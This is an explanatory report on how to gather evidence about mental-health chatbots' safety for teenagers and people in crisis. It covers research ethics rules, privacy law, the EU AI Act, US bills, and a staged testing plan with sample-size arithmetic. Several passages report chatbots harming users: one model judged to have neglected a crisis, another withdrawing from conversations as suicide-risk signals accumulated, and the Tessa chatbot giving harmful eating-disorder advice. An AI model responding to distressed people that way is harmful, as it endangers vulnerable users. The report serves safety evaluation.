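There is little evidence from completed trials of generative chatbots with suicidal people. The only randomized trial among the 11 studies that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed tested Jaspr Health, a tool for suicidal patients in emergency departments that predates ChatGPT. It improved the delivery of recommended care, but that doesn't show that it made patients less suicidal. In another of the studies, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika (about 30 people) said that it had halted their suicidal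 thoughts, but students harmed by the app may have stopped using it before the survey.

The review may have missed recent trials because its full database search dates from December 2024 and it relied on less systematic monitoring to find later studies. The larger trials of Therabot and ChatGPT enrolled only adults, so they cannot fill the gap for teenagers.

In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) studied psychiatric interviews conducted by AI. They recruited adults in Iran through university channels and social media. Each participant had a text conversation of up to 16 exchanges with GPT-5.6 Terra, using either a version with simple instructions or one that could take notes and look up diagnostic guidance. The team had first tried both versions on simulated patients, including some at risk. Ethics approval still took a long time,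 partly because nobody could specify in advance where a free conversation would lead.

Participants could stop the interview at any time. The model also had instructions to stop if it identified acute danger, such as a risk of suicide. The system would then show a fixed message directing the person to human or emergency support and flag the conversation for a human to review.

Of 113 interviews that ended, six stopped early for safety; participants stopped three and the model stopped three. The records show that the system displayed the messages and flagged the conversations, but not how quickly anyone responded or whether a clinician followed up. To protect privacy, the team had avoided asking for names and contact details, which would have made it difficult to phone anyone. The body dysmorphic disorder trial gave up that privacy so that a clinician could call participants.

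Two psychologists then reviewed 101 of the conversations. In two of these, both with the more elaborate version, at least one psychologist thought the model had neglected a crisis. But the 101 did not include four of the six conversations that had stopped for safety, because those participants had sent fewer than six replies. Leaving out very short conversations makes sense for judging diagnoses but less so for judging safety, since some of the people who found the interview hardest may have left early.

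Of the 80 people who answered the relevant questions afterwards, 15 (19%) agreed that their distress had increased. Eleven of those 15 had felt comfortable talking about personal subjects, so a single satisfaction score could have hidden their distress. Mohammadi and colleagues did not measure distress beforehand or follow participants up, so nobody knows how much it rose or how long it lasted.

Open recruitment brought some people who may have been ill into the study, although it did not target them. The psychologists thought that 43 of the 101 conversations supported a possible diagnosis, including 21 of the 65 with people who said that no professional had ever suggested one. A developer that opens a study to "healthy volunteers" should therefore expect vulnerable people to join, and should have safeguards ready for them.

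### Testing AI-written scams on older people

Some studies deliberately expose people to a controlled version of the danger. In 2025 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 108 older volunteers AI-written phishing emails, which are designed to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. The emails tricked about 11% of the volunteers. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar people could be from about 6% to 18%.

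Consent is difficult in this kind of study because someone who knows which email is fake will not react as a victim would. Researchers can ask people to agree in advance to receive test emails, without telling them when the emails will come or what they will look like. The links must be harmless, and the researchers should explain the deception afterwards and show participants what they missed. But volunteers who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than usual, so the real danger could be greater than measured.

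This method works only when researchers can stop the harm before it happens. For example, they can make a fake link lead to a harmless page. But if a chatbot strengthens someone's delusion, explaining the experiment afterwards may not undo the damage, so researchers cannot ethically give people with psychosis bad replies to study the effects.

### Young people as testers

Teenagers can also help test AI systems without being test subjects. Luis Morales-Navarro and colleagues ran a two-week workshop in which 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the generative model behind a TikTok tool for making filters. The teenagers chose what to examine and raised the question of age bias, which professional audits seldom cover. Their conclusions were similar to the researchers' own.

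The result suggests that young people notice things that adults do not think to test, although bias in filters is a much safer subject than self-harm, and 14 teenagers at a workshop cannot represent all teenagers. Teenagers could be especially useful to adults who pose as teenagers in tests, because nobody has yet shown that such adults write convincingly. For example, a 15-year-old could read a script and point out that nobody her age would disclose so much in the first message.

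A teenager can do that without describing her own mental health or reading a harmful reply. Asking teenagers to provoke a chatbot into discussing suicide or extreme dieting would be riskier, because they would see whatever it wrote. Adults could write to the chatbot instead and show the young advisers only selected passages. The advisers might still not know how someone in crisis writes, unless some of them had been through a crisis and felt ready to draw on that experience.

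### People who still do not enroll

Even a study with broad entry criteria will miss some of the people it most needs to include. Five of the 15 investigators in Bailey and colleagues' survey thought that safety procedures had put off people who wanted to remain anonymous. Those people may be among the most likely to use an anonymous online service. Clinics and schools also filter participants. One investigator said that referring staff sent only the young people they thought could cope with research.

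Illness can also add to distrust. Someone with paranoid beliefs may refuse to give a stranger a phone number and a relative's name. Kivelä and colleagues excluded people with psychotic disorders and accepted only people registered with a Dutch family doctor. Mohammadi and colleagues asked participants for much less, but 88 of the 101 had a bachelor's or master's degree.

Some vulnerable people join a study and then stop answering its prompts. Spangenberg and colleagues cite two studies of people who had recently left psychiatric care, in which participants answered only 14% to 21% of the prompts. In another study they cite, missed answers helped predict suicide attempts. Some of the people the team interviewed doubted they would be able or willing to answer during a crisis.

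Missing survey answers can make a harmful product look safer than it is. In a hypothetical study, 20 of 200 participants deteriorate, and 30% of them answer the final survey, compared with 80% of the rest. The researchers hear from 6 people who got worse and 144 who did not, so they estimate the rate of deterioration at 4% when it is really 10%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would give the same wrong estimate.

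Paying participants, sending shorter surveys and allowing anonymous participation could all bring in more people, although anonymity makes it harder to help someone in danger. A chatbot developer could also use its records to compare how people who decline or drop out of a study use its product with how those who stay use it, but this would mean studying people who had refused to take part or had withdrawn.

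## Research ethics rules and laws on testing with vulnerable people

In the 1970s, ethics committees expected researchers to justify including vulnerable people in studies. Under newer guidelines, researchers should also justify leaving them out.

### From exclusion to fair inclusion

A US national commission wrote the Belmont Report in 1979, a few years after the public learned of the Tuskegee study. Researchers in that study left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment existed. The commission worried that researchers chose people who were easy to find and manipulate. It wrote that some people need protection "even to the point of excluding them from activities which may harm them". It wanted researchers to recruit adults before children and to show that involving vulnerable people was appropriate. The full text is on the US Department of Health and Human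 Services page *Read the Belmont Report*.

The commission thought exclusion could be unsafe. It wrote that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful" and that research can show that accepted practices are dangerous. It left open whether children may take part in studies that carry more than minimal risk and don't directly benefit them.

In 2016, CIOMS reversed the burden of proof by telling health researchers to include children, and adults who cannot consent, "unless a good scientific reason justifies their exclusion". Fear of a lawsuit is not a scientific reason. CIOMS also thinks people have learned the wrong lesson from thalidomide, because a trial in very few pregnant women would probably have revealed the danger before thousands of others took the drug. That is plausible because thalidomide harmed a large share of the babies exposed early in pregnancy, but a small trial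 would have missed a risk as rare as the one suspected with dolutegravir.

CIOMS still limits research with children. If a study offers them no benefit, the risk must be no more than minimal, although a committee can allow slightly more when the research has compelling social value and can't be done with adults. Researchers should also study adults first if a condition affects both groups, unless only children can provide the data. That exception could matter for chatbots because a trial in adults, though it can reveal some dangers, can't show whether a 14-year-old comes to prefer a chatbot to her friends.

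The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki in 2024. According to *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration*, the new text describes people as being in "a situation of more vulnerability as research participants", for reasons that may be fixed or may change. This description fits chatbot users, who may be vulnerable one month and not the next. Under the revision, researchers should also weigh the harms of excluding people against the harms of including them. They should still study a less vulnerable group where possible, unless leaving people out would worsen the disparities they face.

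The Declaration of Helsinki does not justify leaving simulated teenagers out of tests with simulated users, because those tests have no human participants to harm. The Declaration is not a law, and it concerns medical research, so a software company can ignore it more easily than a hospital can.

### The US rules for children

Federal regulations in the United States have a separate part for research with children, known as Subpart D (of 45 CFR 46). An institutional review board (IRB), the American name for a research ethics committee, must fit each study into one of the four categories in HHS's *Common Rule Subpart D*:

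| Type of study | Main conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Suitable arrangements for permission and assent | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, no direct benefit | Experiences comparable to the child's usual ones, and vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition | Both parents, with some exceptions |
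| Other research on a serious problem affecting children | Approval by the Secretary of HHS, after consulting experts and the public | Both parents, with some exceptions |

Assent is a child's own agreement to take part in research. Failing to object does not count as assent, so a teenager who keeps using an app after its terms change has not assented to an experiment. An IRB can waive assent if the children are too young to be consulted, or if the study offers them an important benefit they cannot get elsewhere.

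Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. This definition is hard to apply to chatbots. A researcher could argue that talking to a chatbot is part of daily life, since two-thirds of American children aged 9 to 17 have used one, but a common activity can still be dangerous, and children don't use unreleased models in daily life. The standard also depends on whose daily life counts. If researchers used the daily life of a child in a violent home, they could justify exposing the worst-off children to the greatest risks. Most experts therefore use the daily life of healthy children in safe surroundings.

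Suppose a researcher asks a 15-year-old girl which of 20 chatbot replies to an invented, lonely teenager sound patronizing. Adults have read every reply in advance. An IRB would probably find minimal risk and approve the study with one parent's permission and the girl's assent. The same survey of adults could be exempt from review, but HHS doesn't extend that exemption to surveys of children, so the IRB would have to review this one. If the replies were about suicide and the girl had recently attempted it, the IRB might well put the study in a higher risk category.

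Suppose the same girl is in distress and talks freely to an unreleased model. Nobody can read the replies in advance, so the IRB would almost certainly find more than minimal risk. To use the second category, the developer would need good reason to expect the model to help her, such as results from adults. It would also have to show that the balance of risk and benefit was at least as good as with the alternatives, including a human counselor. That would be hard for a general model built mostly for office work and code. A clinician who followed the conversation would make it safer, but the clinician's help would not count as a benefit of talking to the model.

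The third category is also hard to meet, because it allows only slightly more than minimal risk and the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the girl's own disorder or condition. A study of whether a model is ready for release would mostly produce knowledge about the model. The only remaining option is approval by the Secretary of HHS, which is slow and rarely used. In practice the IRB would refuse, and it would be right to do so if the developer had not yet tested the model with distressed adults.

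Parental permission can also affect who takes part. Most of the young people in the RAND survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and a permission form could reveal it to their parents. Under Subpart D, an IRB can waive permission where requiring it would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children, if the researchers protect the child in another way. CIOMS suggests an independent advocate, or a trusted relative, friend or doctor whom the young person chooses. This would be better than a message to the parents for someone like the Youth AI Safety Institute's fictional 14-year-old, who was afraid of her father.

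### Experiments that need no ethics review

HHS's *Research with Children FAQs* explains that Subpart D applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports. The FDA has similar rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, regardless of who funds them. Many universities review all their research with people, most journals ask for proof of ethics approval, and Maryland applies the federal rules to research regardless of funding. But a company can often run an experiment without ethics review if it funds the work itself, the product is not a medical device, and it does not plan to publish in a journal.

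Koko, a nonprofit, runs an online peer support service where users describe a problem anonymously and other users write back. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had provided support to about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The people offering support could let GPT-3 draft a reply, then edit it or send it as it was. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than those written by people alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko withdrew the feature anyway. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt "weird, empty".

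Critics objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without their informed consent or an ethics review. Morris had seemed to say that recipients learned of the bot's role only afterwards. He replied that this was a misunderstanding, that users knew a bot had helped write the replies, and that nobody was chatting with GPT-3 directly. He also said that Koko collected no identifying information and that the feature added no risk.

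This defense is partly right, because a person supervised GPT-3's messages to each recipient, which is more protection than most chatbot users have. But knowing that a bot helped write a message is not the same as agreeing to take part in a test of it. Morris was also judging the risk of his own product, and ethics committees exist so that someone else makes that judgment. The experiment produced little evidence, because the ratings show that people liked the messages but not whether anyone felt better the next day or whether the most distressed recipients reacted differently.

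It is debatable whether Koko's experiment was research. The Belmont commission defined research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it said that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. Koko compared two kinds of message and Morris shared the findings publicly, so the experiment arguably met that definition. A company that made the same comparison only to choose between two versions of a feature, and kept the result private, could more easily call it product development. The rules can therefore make secrecy the easier choice. Morris was criticized largely because he was open about what Koko had done.

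OpenAI's live experiments with new models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because developers usually run such experiments without asking each user. Developers can reasonably object to a full ethics review of every update, because weeks of delay would also hold up fixes to a model that is answering suicidal people badly. That objection is weaker when a developer sets out to study people in crisis or deliberately gives them a less cautious model. Review can also help investigators, and some suicide researchers in the survey by Bailey and colleagues said the process had made them more confident about their studies.

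### Privacy law

Even when no ethics committee is involved, privacy law limits which conversations a developer can keep and study. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law from 1998, the operator of an online service needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children that young or the operator knows the user is one. The Federal Trade Commission tightened its rules under the act in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. They may not keep children's data indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to give it to another company for training AI.

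Under COPPA, a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has few duties toward a 12-year-old until it knows her age. It then needs her parent's consent, but closing the account and deleting the data is cheaper. Deletion protects her privacy but removes the record of how the model responded to her. COPPA gives companies some reason not to look very hard for users under 13. It does not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, so it doesn't explain why a developer has published nothing about them.

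In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets children consent for themselves from age 16 when an online service relies on consent to use their data, though countries can lower the age to 13. It gives extra protection to health data, which would include many conversations about suicide or eating disorders. Researchers can use such data for scientific purposes with safeguards, but the details depend partly on national law.

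In July 2026, the EU also began allowing more developers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data, restrict access to any sensitive data they use, and delete it on time. A developer could perhaps rely on this to check whether its model gives worse answers to people who mention schizophrenia. It is less clear whether "bias" would cover a model that gives bad answers to everyone in a crisis, and the law doesn't require anyone to run such checks.

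CIOMS asks for more than many privacy laws require. Under its guidance, companies holding records that researchers could mine for health studies, such as search queries, should seek authorization for this use. Researchers may usually use records from routine care unless the patient objects, but they need explicit consent "in contexts of heightened vulnerability". A suicidal crisis is certainly such a context, and a very bad time to ask for consent. An ethics committee can waive consent for data already collected if the research would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. An automated count of poor AI replies could plausibly qualify, but giving outside researchers the full transcripts would be much harder to justify.

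### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own rules for testing AI on people, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed purposes, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products. *Article 60* allows companies to test such systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, a program supervised by regulators. A company needs a written plan covering the test's methods, population and monitoring. Participants must also give free and informed consent in advance under *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

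The law does not exclude vulnerable people from these tests. Under Article 60, a company must make sure that participants who are vulnerable "due to their age or disability" are appropriately protected. This wording, which is narrower than the Declaration of Helsinki's, clearly covers a 15-year-old but perhaps not a previously healthy adult who became suicidal last week.

General chatbots don't normally fall under these testing rules because answering everyday questions is not one of the listed purposes. A chatbot sold for grading students could, for example, and so could a therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device. Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them for "systemic risks", but the rules don't require any particular test with minors or people in crisis. The act also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability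 or social situation to distort their behavior in a way that causes significant harm. This ban can apply to chatbots, but a developer can comply without publishing any evidence.

Many of the AI Act's high-risk rules have also been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments moved the obligations for AI used for listed purposes from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets countries permit real-world testing of a further group of products, which includes vehicles but not chatbots.

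Another amendment may matter more for evidence about chatbots. Orrick reports that the EU's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a description that fits ChatGPT. The office can demand information and carry out inspections, so it could ask a developer how its model answers teenagers, but it won't necessarily do so.

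### When a safety test can be a crime

Some child-safety tests can break the law. Many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, often including images made by AI, and a tester's good intentions may be no defense. A developer that wants to know whether people could use its image model to make such images can't simply test this by trying to generate them.

The EU's July amendments to the AI Act make the problem more pressing by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Orrick says the ban also covers systems not designed to generate such material if their inadequate safeguards make that output foreseeable and reproducible. Developers therefore need to know that their safeguards work, but the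 most direct way to test them may be illegal. The ban is subject to a "without right" defense under national law, so a tester's legal position may differ between countries.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to carry out such tests under strict conditions. This is sensible because it allows the tests without creating a general exemption that offenders could claim. The tests could also reveal a model's faults before it is released and harms a child.

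These criminal laws account for only a small part of the evidence gap. It is generally legal to test how a chatbot answers a 13-year-old who wants to lose weight, so a developer can't cite the law as its reason for not doing so.

### Duties to produce evidence

American drug law both requires and rewards studies in children. The laws and bills on chatbots consist almost entirely of requirements, and most of these call for safeguards without requiring evidence that the safeguards work.

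California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires safety protocols and reporting for companion chatbots, as Mock and Parham note. Operators must publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also report to the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral. A company that reports 9,000 referrals may have reached 90% of 10,000 users who needed one, or 9% of 100,000. An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide themselves. Legislators removed that requirement, though it would have provided better evidence about the chatbots' responses.

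In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed more demanding rules in the SAFE KIDS Act. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that the bill would require risk assessments before a chatbot becomes available to children, and annual independent child-safety audits with public summaries. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

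Independent audits would improve on system cards, because developers choose what to put in those. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports that the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law called for independent testing when the product launched, arguing that nobody can hold companies to their promises while they regulate themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute then tested the product, though no law required the test, but it could not see OpenAI's live data, which an auditor with legal powers might be able to see.

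The audits' usefulness would depend on what the auditors examined. An auditor could confirm that a company has a crisis protocol without reading any conversations. A yearly audit could describe a model that the company had already replaced. If the duties covered only chatbots "available to children", a company with an adults-only rule might claim to be exempt, even if many children had joined with false birth dates.

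Congress was still divided over a broader package of child-safety bills in August. The House had passed its version in June by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, including privacy safeguards for children and "family accounts" that would let parents manage a child's use of a chatbot. The two chambers planned to negotiate in the fall (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*).

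The duty of care in the Senate version applies mainly to social media platforms. If lawmakers extended it to chatbots, it could both encourage and discourage testing. A company would want test results to show a court that it had taken reasonable care, but if a test found a serious fault, a grieving family could use the result as evidence that the company knew about it. Some lawyers might then advise against testing, much as fear of liability has led drug companies to keep suicidal people out of trials.

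States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and opposes blanket bans and age verification. Another argument against bans is that a company with no legitimate young users has less reason to study how its model responds to them. But a ban may still be justified if a product is dangerous enough, and a standard of "documented harms" is hard to meet when nobody has collected the evidence.

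In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in September that technology companies were also seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products from the laws. A law that covered only companion apps, for instance, could miss the general chatbots that most teenagers use.

The FDA could demand much stronger evidence, but only for medical devices, and whether a chatbot is one depends largely on what its maker says it is for. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression may therefore need clinical trials, while a company whose general chatbot gives millions of people advice about depression usually does not. This gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. In November 2025, when the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI devices for mental health, it asked outside advisers how it should assess them, including ones for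 children.

The FDA can reward the maker of a patented drug for studying it in children with six more months without competitors. That valuable reward would be hard to copy for AI, because developers have no such monopoly to extend. Lawmakers could instead offer some legal protection to companies that test their models on vulnerable users' conversations, publish the results and promptly fix the problems they find. The protection would have to be narrow, or a careless company could use a token test to escape liability. Regulators would also need to specify which tests qualify, as the FDA does by first sending the drug company a written request that sets out the studies it wants, including the ages of the children.

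## How a lab could gather the evidence in stages

When a company tests a medicine in children, it usually already has results from adults, so it can limit the pediatric studies to what those results leave uncertain. An AI lab could similarly test its system with other users first, then limit its studies of vulnerable users to the questions that remain.

### How pediatric drug trials borrow from adults

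The main guide to this method is FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), which comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and manufacturers. A developer first compares how the disease, the interaction between drug and body, and patients' response to treatment differ between children and adults. It then plans studies to fill the remaining gaps and checks whether the results support its assumptions.

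Similarity is a matter of degree. Many causes of heart failure differ between adults and children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, is similar in both, so adult results can apply to children who have it. If the overall evidence of similarity is strong, the developer may only need to find the dose that gives children the same blood levels that worked in adults. If the evidence is weak, the developer may have to run a randomized trial in children.

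Regulators used to reject extrapolating safety data from adults to children. They now accept some extrapolation, but a developer must still look for harms that only children can suffer. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow a child's growth, which no trial in adults would reveal.

The FDA also strongly recommends including adolescents in adult trials, or studying them in parallel, when the two groups are similar enough. If a company waits until the drug is approved for adults, doctors start prescribing it to adolescents off-label, and fewer families join the trial.

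A lab could make three similar comparisons for a chatbot. It could ask whether teenagers describe a crisis as adults do, whether the product handles their messages the same way, and whether they react to the replies as adults would. An explicit statement of suicidal intent may read much the same at 16 as at 26, so adult tests are reasonable evidence that a model will recognize one from a teenager. Teenagers' hints are more likely to differ from adults'. Parental alerts have no adult equivalent, so adult trials can't show how teenagers react to them.

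Extrapolating from adults to younger people is harder to justify for chatbots than for drugs. A pharmacologist can measure whether a child and an adult have the same amount of a drug in their blood, but an AI lab has no comparable measure of how two people take in the same reply. The lab should therefore be more cautious about assuming that teenagers will respond like adults.

### A sequence for a chatbot

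Several researchers have proposed testing medical AI in phases. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, modeled their phases on those of drug trials. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, proposed phases for language models in therapy, and Stanford HAI describes their later framework for judging whether an application is ready for clinical use. Bunge and Desage's Thera-Turing Test comes closest to a full sequence. According to Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, it runs from simulated clients to large-scale deployment, with repeat tests after launch.

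The sequence below combines these proposals with methods from drug trials and suicide research. It is not an established protocol, and the thresholds are illustrative. A "serious failure" is a reply that clinicians would expect to put someone in danger.

| Step | What it must show before the next step | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with simulated users and posed accounts | No serious failures in at least 300 independent conversations for each vulnerable group | A serious failure, until the lab has fixed the model and restarted the count |
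| Review by clinicians and people who have been through a crisis | The conversations are realistic and the replies acceptable | A dangerous reply that the automated judge had approved |
| Low-risk tasks with consenting participants | Participants understand the replies, and staff answer every practice alert | Lasting distress, or a missed alert |
| Supervised conversations with clinicians on call | Clinicians rarely need to step in, and participants do no worse than a comparison group | A serious failure that reaches a participant, or more deterioration than in the comparison group |
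| Limited release with monitoring | The failure rate stays below a limit set in advance | A rate above the limit, or a death or serious injury, until independent experts have reviewed it |

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues carried out much of the first two steps in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (2026). Their German chatbot helps depressed people aged 14 to 29 plan activities that might improve their mood. An ethics board approved tests with simulated users as an intermediate step before any human used the chatbot. Ten clinicians then read 48 conversations and rated the safety of the chatbot's messages at 5.9 on a scale from 0 to 6.

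The same clinicians gave the simulated users only 2.75 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. Many of these users went along with whatever the chatbot suggested, so the high safety score comes mostly from easy conversations. A lab with this result should write more difficult simulated users before it recruits any teenagers. It should also have adults test the finished app through posed accounts.

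Clinicians can also find failures that a simple safety score would miss. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time. The therapists scored 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking.

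Those replies may have contained no dangerous advice, but a person in crisis might still feel abandoned. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that cutting off such a conversation may itself be harmful. Judd and colleagues acknowledge that therapists may differ greatly from the people who turn to chatbots in a crisis, so the therapists' ratings cannot show how the replies affect those people.

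People who have been through a crisis should therefore review the replies too. Golden and Aboujaoude found that none of the evaluation frameworks they examined, including their own, reported involving such people in writing its criteria. These reviewers may know why a reply that looks correct would not help. Saltz and Leibowicz note, for example, that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a hospital against their will.

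For the low-risk tasks, adults who have recovered from a crisis could judge replies that staff had read in advance. Teenagers could use the chatbot for homework, with a parent's permission and their own assent. The makers of Terabot, a Polish chatbot for people with schizophrenia, similarly tried it with a non-clinical group before patients, according to *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*. During these tasks the lab should also send practice alerts to its on-call clinicians, including at night, to make sure someone will answer when a participant depends on it.

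In the Therabot trial, clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot wrote before a participant saw it. That made the trial safer, but as Golden and Aboujaoude point out, it limits what the results can show about the chatbot without supervision. A lab could begin its supervised conversations the same way and count every blocked message as a failure, even though it harmed nobody. Once clinicians were blocking very few messages, the lab could let the chatbot reply directly and keep clinicians on call.

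A lab could start these conversations with adults who have moderate depression, then move to adults with recent suicidal thoughts, and then to older teenagers. Half of each group could use the new model and half the model already on sale, with the same clinicians available to both. That would show whether the new model is better or worse than what people use now.

A product that does well in a study can still fail in ordinary use. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an AI system that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists in a large study of past cases. It failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out. A chatbot might also fail because a child is using a parent's account, or because it gives a crisis number that doesn't work in the user's country.

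A limited release can reveal such problems while they affect relatively few people. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports a pilot that followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months, while clinicians reviewed the automated safeguards. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used 20,000 real conversations to study Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash's developers trained its separate safety system on data from real use instead of invented examples, which should help it detect indirect signs of suicide risk.

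### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a model fails seriously in a share *p* of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence, the lab sets this chance to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

If a lab finds no serious failures in 300 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If it finds none in 3,000, the rate could be as high as about 0.1%. Kuhlmeier and colleagues tested 48 conversations, so even if none contained a serious failure, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

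Conversations with the same person are not independent. If a chatbot handles one of a user's conversations well, it will probably handle that user's next one well too, so the second adds less information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and *r* is the correlation between them. If 300 people hold 10 conversations each and the correlation is 0.3:

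1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

3,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 810

The 3,000 conversations therefore count as only about 810, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. At this correlation, conversations with the same 300 people can never count as more than 1,000, however many the lab runs, so the limit can't fall below 0.3% unless the lab recruits more people. The lab also has to take the correlation from other data or assume it, because a study without failures can't show whether failures cluster in certain people.

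Simulated conversations have the same problem. If a lab generates 3,000 of them from 30 profiles and the correlation is again 0.3, they count as only about 98 independent conversations, which gives a limit of 3%. Adding a hundred profiles would lower that limit far more than adding thousands of conversations with the same 30.

The rule of no failures in 300 conversations is strict enough that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 26% chance of breaking it. A failure should therefore lead to investigation and repair, but it need not end the project. However, a lab must not simply repeat the test until the model passes, and it should report every attempt. A model that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

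Even 3,000 independent conversations are too few to rule out rare, severe harm. If each of the estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal intent in a week had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,200 serious failures a week. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 120 a week, but a study of 3,000 conversations would have only a 26% chance of finding even one.

The lab would need about 30,000 independent conversations with people in crisis, all with clinicians on call, to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs about once in 10,000 conversations. Few labs could recruit that many people, and it would be hard to justify exposing so many before release. The lab must therefore keep looking for rare failures once the product is in use.

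Clinicians who read only the conversations flagged by an automated system will never find the failures it misses. Suppose the system flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and clinicians find 50 serious failures among them. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 and find two more. That suggests the system missed about 200 failures, four times as many as it caught. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases, but without the random sample the lab would not know that the system was missing serious failures.

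Monitoring conversations also can't show what happens after a user closes the app. Golden and Aboujaoude recommend a system like the one the World Health Organization runs for medicines, which pools reports of harm from many countries. Evaluators would agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign and how many reports should lead to a new review or a product's withdrawal. The reports could reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for.

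### Would it be better to keep these users out?

The Youth AI Safety Institute urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until its safeguards work. An advantage of this pause is that OpenAI would lose its teenage users until it had the missing evidence, which would give it a reason to finish its tests. There is also precedent for taking a chatbot away from vulnerable people. Tessa, a chatbot for eating disorders, had to be withdrawn after it gave harmful advice, according to *Insights from fifteen years of real-world development, testing and implementation*.

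But a pause works only if the company can tell who is a teenager, and ChatGPT did not reliably do so in the Institute's tests. Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders don't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. If OpenAI withdrew the teen version, some of its users would probably leave, while others would move to the adult version and lose the protections they had.

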